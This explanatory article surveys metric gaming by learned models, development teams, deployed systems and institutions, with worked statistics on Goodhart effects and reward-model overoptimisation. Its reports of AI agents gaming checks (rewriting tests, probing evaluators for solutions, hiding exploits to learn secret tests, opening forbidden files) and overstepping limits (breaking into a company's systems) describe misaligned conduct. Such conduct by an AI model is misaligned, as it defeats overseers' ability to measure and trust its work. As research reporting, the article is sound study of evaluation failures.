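# How a metric is gamed by models, teams, deployed systems and institutions

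## What is metric gaming, and what separates the four levels?

Metric gaming happens when a number that people use to judge or steer something rises by means that do not produce a matching improvement in what they care about. Schools, hospitals and banks had this problem long before machine learning existed. It also matters a good deal in machine learning, because training a model largely consists of pushing a number up or down. Gaming can occur in a learned model, in the team that builds and tests the model, in a deployed system whose outputs change the data it later receives, or in an institution that reorganises itself around the number.

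Suppose a school's head judges the maths teachers by their pupils' average mark in a yearly exam. The average mark is the *metric*, and the pupils' grasp of mathematics, which the head wants it to represent, is the *goal*. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of the metric. It is weak if the head glances at the averages once a year and strong if pay and contracts depend on them. A teacher under that pressure can raise the average by teaching mathematics better. She can also drill last year's questions, persuade the weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day, or correct the answer sheets afterwards. These methods are *gaming* because they raise the metric but leave the pupils' grasp of mathematics roughly unchanged.

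The answer-sheet example is real. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists cheating scandals among teachers and principals in six American states, all after education policy began to rely heavily on test scores. It adds that an honest teacher who inherits a class with doctored marks may lose her job when the marks fall back to an ordinary level.

The definition does not depend on motive. A teacher who drills her pupils on past exam papers may sincerely think this is good teaching, but their average score still overstates what they know. *Deliberate gaming* is the narrower term for cases where the evidence shows intent. People disagree about whether all gaming requires intent.

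A metric can also be poor without anyone having gamed it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records in which a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the best predictors of a future stroke. The researchers had billing codes rather than direct data on strokes. Those codes exist only for people who can get to a doctor, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. The gap between metric and goal was there from the start. Gaming also requires a process that raises the metric and widens that gap in doing so.

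### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three sentences from the social sciences stand behind nearly all discussion of the subject, and people often treat them as one.

The first came from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries began trying to control inflation by setting targets for some measure of the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure that had until then tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), Goodhart recalls that this led him to remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based only on some limited observation and no deeper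 analysis.

Later work gave the observation some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports a comparison across a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. This is a better test than a before-and-after comparison, since the oil shock of 1973–74 disturbed targeted and untargeted measures alike. The paper attributes the difference to private individuals responding to the targeting. The way the targets were chosen could also explain it, though, because central banks had picked the measures with the steadiest records. The best record among several usually owes something to luck, so those measures could be expected to become less steady even if nobody had reacted to the target.

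In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who evaluated social programmes, wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples shows both effects. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, including, it seemed, some he had not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and sentencing less just.

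The third sentence is usually quoted as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the spread of audit in British universities. She adapted it from a line in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996): "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

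The three sentences make different claims about the school exam. Goodhart's concerns prediction. If the school uses marks to guide its decisions, they stop forecasting how pupils will do at university. Strathern's concerns the exam as a measure. If everyone expects a good mark and works towards it, the mark no longer distinguishes strong pupils from weak ones. Only Campbell's implies that pupils may end up learning less mathematics than before. It also treats corruption as a matter of degree, increasing as the marks are used more. Strathern's wording allows no exceptions, which makes it the easiest of the three to refute, because a target that nobody presses very hard may remain a decent measure for years.

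### Four ways for the link to break

None of the three explains *how* the link between metric and goal breaks down. The usual starting point for that question is Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) turned into a short formal paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the paper, a regulator (anyone who selects or controls) cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse of the statistical relationship between G and M that the optimising itself causes. They distinguish four mechanisms.

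The *regressional* mechanism has the model M = G + noise. Whoever selects for a high M selects for a high G and, unavoidably, for lucky noise too. Suppose that goal and noise are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that some candidate's metric reads 3. Goal and noise enter the sum on equal terms, so on average each supplies half of it. The expected value of the goal is 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. The general rule for normal variables with mean 0 multiplies the reading by the goal's share of the total variance:

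E[G | M = 3] = 3 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

The goal has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around this value, so the chance that it is actually 3 or higher is less than 2%. A less noisy metric narrows the gap between the reading and the expected goal. With a noise variance of 0.25, the same reading of 3 would imply an expected goal of 2.4.

Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the metric and the goal differ. It is benign because the highest reading is still the best bet. A reading of 4 implies an expected goal of 2, which is more than 1.5. It does harm when people take the reading as the goal's true value. A second measurement with independent errors corrects this, which is why machine-learning researchers hold back some of their data for testing.

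*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply on the same forum, argues that this is not a Goodhart effect, because the metric was imperfect before anyone selected on it and becomes no worse at the top. The worked example partly supports this, since the best estimate of the goal is half the reading at every point on the scale. But the correlation between metric and goal falls from about 0.71 across all candidates to about 0.31 among those reading above 3. The reply grants that correlations usually shrink in a narrowed range and doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. Whether this is a Goodhart effect therefore depends on what one means by the link between metric and goal. The rule for estimating the goal still holds after selection, but the metric is much less useful for ranking the candidates who got through.

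This reassurance also depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, M = G + noise, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the noise is normal. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but far more common than enormous values of the goal, and the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top readings. Higher readings are then more likely to come from very large errors, so picking the highest is no longer the best bet.

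The *extremal* mechanism can occur without noise. The relationship between the metric M and the goal G holds over the range where people observed it but changes beyond that range, so that G = M + x up to some value a and G = M + y above it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so storm damage no longer follows the measured speed. Garrabrant's own example is basketball, where height helps, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. He also gives a mathematical version in which metric and goal are correlated, but only points inside a circle around zero are possible. Drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest metric improves both quantities at first. With enough draws, the chosen point sits at the edge of the circle, where the metric is at its maximum and the goal is back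 near zero.

In the *causal* case, someone intervenes on the metric by a route that does not pass through the goal. A common cause X drives both the metric M and the goal G, so changing M directly leaves G unchanged. A boy who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow makes this mistake, while a teacher who rewrites the marks exploits it. Garrabrant distinguishes this mechanism from the others by testing whether the problem disappears when one only selects among existing cases by their metric, without acting to change it, as when someone chooses tall players from a crowd.

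The *adversarial* mechanism involves a second agent whose goal, W, differs from the regulator's. Let M = G + X, where X is whatever else pushes the metric up. The agent knows the regulator will select on M, so it makes X high wherever W is high, and the regulator ends up selecting for W. Aspiring professionals who lie about their height are a small example. Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives as a separate branch, since a regulator who pays for the metric adds M to the agent's existing goals. They name this branch after a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original observation about money.

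The first three categories describe what happens to a statistical relationship, but the fourth describes who is to blame. The forum reply raised this point and added that categories defined in different terms are hard to prove exclusive or complete. Manheim, who had meanwhile written *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), answered that every failure among several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the player who lies about his height breaks the link causally, by setting the metric directly, and his wish for a contract explains why he does it. The ways a link breaks and the agents who break it therefore need separate lists.

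### Where the optimising happens

The four levels sort cases by where the optimising happens, regardless of its effect on the statistics. At the model level, a training algorithm adjusts a model towards a higher reward, or a trained model searches for actions that score well. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules of its environment allowed it. At the team level, people build many versions of a model, look at the scores, and keep or publish the best performers. At the deployed system level, predictions or rankings reach the public, people respond, and their responses become the next batch of data. At the institution level, managers, staff and suppliers rearrange their work around a number that money or standing depends on.

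| Level | What optimises | What it can vary | Where its feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A training algorithm, or a trained model at work on a task | The model's parameters; its answers and actions | A reward or loss during training; checks and scores within the task |
| Team | Developers who choose among versions | Training data, settings, the software around the model in a test, and which result to publish | Scores on benchmarks and leaderboards |
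| Deployed system | The cycle of output, public response and updating | What people see, and through that what they do | Clicks, viewing time and other records that the system has helped to create |
| Institution | Managers, staff and suppliers who answer for a target | Budgets, staffing, record-keeping, which cases to take on | Published results, pay, funding, inspections |

The two lists cut across each other, because the error behind the reading of 3 can occur at all four levels. If a training process keeps the answers that an automatic rater marks highest, and the rater makes errors, the winning answers owe part of their marks to those errors. On the assumptions above, a team that tries sixty versions of a model on one noisy test can expect about one reading of 3 or more, and if it announces that version, the version's expected merit is still 1.5. A video site may promote whatever drew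 the most clicks in its first hour, some of them by chance. Promotion then brings more clicks, which seem to confirm a result that was partly luck. A ministry may reward the hospitals with last year's best figures, although a few of them merely had a mild winter. The arithmetic is the same each time, but different people would have to act differently: whoever built the rater, the people who decide what the team reports, the operators of the site, or the ministry. Whether the four levels amount to one mechanism in four places is an open question.

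The level also doesn't determine the mechanism. Thomas and Uminsky recount that when English hospitals had to meet targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. This is a causal break, because the hospitals changed the metric directly. The hospital with the mild winter belongs to the same level, but its figures make it look better than it is through noise alone.

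A case can also belong to two levels, or involve the people who set the target. Goodhart made the second point when he compared his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy rules change. Goodhart considered his own law more general, observing that the authorities who announce a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the outcome.

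### Precedents for the four levels

The four-level scheme combines areas of research that developed largely separately: reward hacking in machine learning, the statistics of reusing one test set many times, predictions that alter what they predict, and the older study of performance targets in economics and public administration. No single paper appears to set out exactly these four levels.

Thomas and Uminsky come closest to the four levels, but their distinction gives only two. They separate reward hacking, which they describe as typically a matter of an algorithm's internal behaviour, from systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour, and they focus on the latter. Their second level includes English hospitals, YouTube's recommendations and the fraudulent accounts at the bank Wells Fargo, although only YouTube's case involves an algorithm that learns from the behaviour it has influenced.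 Manheim's paper on multiparty dynamics distinguishes one agent from several, which separates a lone model from an institution but has no particular place for a development team.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) connects more of the literatures. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper starts from the Goodhart mechanisms and reward hacking, then observes that the problem becomes strategic once metrics drive decisions and so change the data. This is the step from a model to a deployed system. The paper applies this only to participants' incentives in federated learning and offers no general scheme.

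*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) divides gaming differently, into two regimes named after Goodhart and Campbell. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and an agent shifts effort from what the evaluator doesn't check to what it does. In the Campbell regime, a more capable agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, which makes the evaluation worse. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. The distinction is useful at every level, since a hospital can keep unclear records just as a model can write code that a reviewer can't assess. Because it applies to every level, it can't replace the division into levels.

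*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, lists three examples of metric gaming together without making these distinctions: classifiers tuned to pass a fairness test while they still discriminate by proxy, clinical algorithms that optimise predicted cost instead of patients' outcomes, and models trained on human feedback that learn to deceive the reward model, the component that scores their answers. A team does the tuning, so a remedy has to reach the developers. The deception arises in the model during training, possibly against the wishes of everyone on the team. The clinical algorithms may not be an example of gaming at all. If their developers used cost as a stand-in for health from the start, the link between the two was already as weak as the one between billing codes and strokes before anyone had optimised anything.

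## How does a learned model game a metric?

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is the *reward*, and the model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses among possible answers or actions. The adjustment ignores how an attempt earned its score, so an exploit that scores well becomes more common in the same way as good work does.

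Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of automatic tests. In 1% of attempts, the model happens to write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Such a program always passes but solves nothing. The other 99% are honest attempts, and 30% of those pass. Now suppose the developers discard the failures and train the model to imitate the attempts that passed, which is a crude form of reinforcement learning. The exploit made up 1% of the attempts, but it makes up 3.3% of the passes:

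0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.033

If honest attempts keep passing at the same rate, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1/0.3. Its share rises to 10% after two rounds, 27% after three and 55% after four.

The developers wanted working programs, and the model could learn the exploit without any idea of what a test is. The exploit only had to turn up occasionally and score well while most honest attempts failed. If 90% of the honest attempts had passed, the odds of an attempt using the exploit would have grown by only a ninth per round, and the exploit would have needed about 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. This suggests that a model is most likely to learn an exploit on hard tasks with weak checks.

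*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the several sources that rewards come from in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Some developers replace the people with another AI system. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

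A metric that reduces a complicated judgement to one number can give very different answers the same score. A checker that reads only the last line of a proof can't tell a valid argument from a fabricated one. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also derives this shift of effort mathematically. Wang and colleagues list increasingly bold exploits. A model may pad its answers or flatter the reader, invent reasoning to fit an answer, exploit a judge's known biases, or rewrite the tests and logs. They expect models to move along this list as they become more capable, but this is part of a hypothesis about why reward hacking occurs.

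A model can rewrite a test file without any further training. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using tools. It may search the disk, find a file of answers and open it without any change to its parameters. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent cases of gaming learned during training and of gaming during a test. In a training run at the AI company Anthropic, agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned, and to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic rolled the run back. The UK's AI Security Institute caught agents probing the evaluation software during a test to see whether it would leak the solution.

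An exploit learned in training reappears wherever developers use the model, while one that an agent finds during a test may depend on a single misplaced file. The two are hard to separate completely, because training can also produce a general habit of looking for shortcuts. Phan and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding models for simple kinds of gaming led them to tamper with the reward itself. But an agent may also search for an answer file because it takes literally a prompt that asks for the highest possible score. Its behaviour in the test does not show which explanation is right.

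### When is a reward hackable?

Researchers usually call the metric in training the *proxy reward* and the value of what the developers want the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an increase in the proxy reward could possibly come with a decrease in the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

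J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two reward functions. The functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and changing to a policy with a higher expected reward under one function can never lower the expected reward under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. The proxy and the true reward rank these two options in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy rewards.

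This holds only while the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. Allowing a little randomness makes the safe-looking proxy hackable. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten. The attic robot scores higher on the proxy (1 to 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 to 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest when a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow throughout. Suppose two functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best on both, another is worst on both, and a coin toss between them can produce any value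 in between. For any third policy, one coin weight matches its proxy reward and one matches its true reward. If these weights differed, tossing a coin weighted halfway between them would give a policy that beats the third on one function and loses to it on the other, making the pair hackable. The weights must therefore agree for every policy, so the functions give the same ranking.

The theorem still applies even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Later accounts tend to describe the paper less precisely. Wang and colleagues, for example, say that under its definition optimising the proxy lowers the true reward, but hackability requires only that the proxy misranks some pair of policies.

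That makes the theorem less alarming, because almost every realistic metric is hackable in this sense, including ones that no training process will ever exploit. The definition also treats the two functions alike, so a proxy counts as hackable if some very good behaviour scores poorly on it. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and accept that their definition may be too strict.

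*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary pattern of behaviour such as typical human driving. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. When the researchers trained a policy to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than before. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in training on human feedback.

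*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one. The definition requires a proxy that was reasonable to begin with and an outcome worse than the starting point. A model can therefore lose a good part of its true reward to overoptimisation without meeting the definition, if it still does no worse than it did at the start.

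### The overoptimisation curve

Neither definition specifies how far developers can optimise a proxy reward before the true reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against a small reward model and recorded how the gold score changed.

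In *best-of-n sampling*, one of their methods, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the small reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. This requires no further training, and raising n increases the optimisation pressure.

To measure how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and the original policy π₀ it is

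KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all answers y and the logarithm is natural. The ratio says how many times more likely an answer has become, and the formula averages its logarithm over the answers the new policy gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If a model used to choose evenly among four answers and now always gives the same one, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39.

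For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. A policy that drew only from the top 1/n of the original answers would have a divergence of exactly log n. The best of n random answers sometimes falls outside that top slice, so the policy has moved slightly less far. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of the divergence, d, and found that the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

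The model starts with a reward of 0. α sets how steeply the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The example below uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
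| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of six answers gives three quarters of the possible gain, and the true reward peaks at about 150 answers. At 22,000 it has dropped back to 0.75. The small reward model's score grows roughly in proportion to d, so it rises by about half between 150 and 22,000 answers, and anyone watching only that score would see steady progress. The model at d = 3 is still better than the one at d = 0, so stopping there would not count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. However, the policies at d = 2 and d = 3 are already a misranked pair of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe.

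Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. The return to zero in the toy case, at 24 million answers, is an extrapolation well beyond that range.

They connect the two coefficients to the mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant listed. Ordinary noise in the reward model makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, which affects α. This noise can't explain why the true reward falls after its peak, because a higher proxy reward would still imply a higher expected true reward. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will then find answers far longer than any it learned from. Larger reward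 models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, since they should be harder to mislead.

Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β log d), and both the peak and the decline came at a much larger KL divergence. The same divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation pressure under the two methods. Developers commonly penalise the divergence to stop a model drifting too far. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably increase gold reward at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that results might differ in other settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later obtained better results in their simulations by penalising differences in the situations a policy brings about as well as in the actions it takes.

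*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, and its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve.

The original experiments had left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple selection problem. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so even with a perfect metric the gain grows only as the square root of the divergence. With M comparisons behind the reward model, they prove that the gain can grow no faster than roughly

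√(min{log M, KL})

Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, more optimization pressure brings no further gain. The same limit means that adding data helps slowly, because doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. That test could hardly distinguish the two, but results from larger reward models and noise-free labels favoured the square root. The gold model is again a stand-in for people, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

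None of these experiments involved a model that acted on its evaluator. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do so, and cautioned that the curve might not hold for stronger models that could.

### CheatBench and the agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming contributed to the break-in. Their benchmark, CheatBench, released in September 2026, measures how often agents take a dishonest shortcut when one is available.

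Each CheatBench environment combines an expectation of honest work, a planted opportunity to cheat, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one, an agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image file's metadata points to another file that contains coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read or use the coordinates, but not if it only notices the pointer. The prompts mostly leave the rule implicit, on the reasoning that an interviewer who wants to see a candidate's own work does not list every forbidden trick.

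The ten categories are mathematical research, visual puzzles, creative writing, drawing, menial computation, protein design, office work, board games, software engineering, and sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user wants to hear. Sycophancy is scored by how far a model's probability estimates move. In most of the other categories, the rate is the percentage of attempts in which the agent tried to cheat. The overall rate is an unweighted average of the ten, and it ranged from 11.2% to 77.9% across nine agents. The table gives rounded overall rates and the rates for three of the categories.

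| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46% | 92% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 47% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 70% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
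| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 75% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

The overall cheating rate averages over large differences between task categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but opened a planted proof in most of the mathematical tasks. GPT-6 Sol read the reference text in every creative-writing task but never looked for an existing fix in the software tasks.

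CheatBench mostly measures what agents do when honest attempts keep failing, so these rates do not estimate how often agents cheat in everyday use. In several environments, honest work cannot succeed. The jigsaw puzzle checker rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts a planted number. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and after seven rejections there, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's file just after writing that it should leave the file alone. The drawing competition keeps every valid entry in sixth place. Repeated failure of honest attempts also let the exploit spread in the coding example.

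The types of cheating also differ. In menial computation, where six of the nine agents had a cheating rate of 100%, running code to factor a number counts as cheating because the interviewer has forbidden it. That breaks a clear rule, but it differs from reading an answer key. Failed attempts can count too, so a high rate shows a readiness to cheat but not necessarily an increase in the agent's score.

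A model's CheatBench rate also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, prompts and memory during a test. The rates in the table come from agents running in their own developers' harnesses. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 to a general-purpose harness, its average rate over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%.

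Explicit reminders reduced cheating in most of the four agents the researchers tested. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts cut the overall cheating rate from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra, from 46.0% to 13.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 36.7% to 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, but only from 74.9% to 58.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a longer reminder to solve the problem oneself, the first three agents' rates fell to 4.2%, 16.3% and 22.0%, but Gemini's rose to 79.6%.

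The large drops could mean that the agents had simply misunderstood an unstated rule. This may explain much of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and a chess experiment by other researchers supports it. Their prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms available, which no agent can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment but changed that sentence to ask about playing ability against other players. The share of games in which Astra consulted a chess engine within its reach, which the experiment counted as cheating, fell from 90% to 15%. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for Claude Fable 5.1, which still opened planted proofs in 60% of the mathematical tasks after being told "Don't cheat!".

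The agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This is only a correlation, and an obvious opportunity to cheat might well prompt both the suspicion and the cheating.

Phan and colleagues also ran two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on matched examples from four tasks. Both found fewer of the planted clues than three current agents did, and acted less often on those they found. This suggests that skill at exploring a computer creates more opportunities to cheat, but it doesn't establish that cheating rises steadily with capability. On the full set of examples, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks, 5% of the protein-design tasks and 95% of the creative-writing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra in creative writing. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, has the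 lowest overall cheating rate in the table.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. It is no evidence that the agent doesn't cheat.

### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's best-known metric is the 50% *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can keep running. To estimate it, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

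METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

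The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour reading roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026.

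Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which the attempt does not show. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. All three treatments also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because undetected cases count as successes.

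METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

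METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

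## How does the team that builds a model game its score?

METR's three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one set of runs and differed only in how METR counted the cheating. A company that builds models makes many more choices that affect a score, from what training data to use to which results to publish, and it can game the score through them even if the model never cheats.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than forty ways a team can inflate a result without committing fraud. There are four main routes. A team can report the luckiest of many variants, which is *best-of-N selection*. It can let a test's scores guide so many decisions that the model comes to fit that particular test, which is *adaptive overfitting*. It can train the model on data that contain the test's items or their answers, which is *contamination*. Finally, it can choose the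 test's conditions and leave out the results it likes less. Each route starts from something every competent team does, so it is hard to say where ordinary engineering stops.

### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a team has twenty variants of a model that each answer exactly half of all questions of some kind. The team tests every variant on its own random set of 25 questions. The standard error of each score, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1, or 10 points. The team then announces the highest of the twenty scores.

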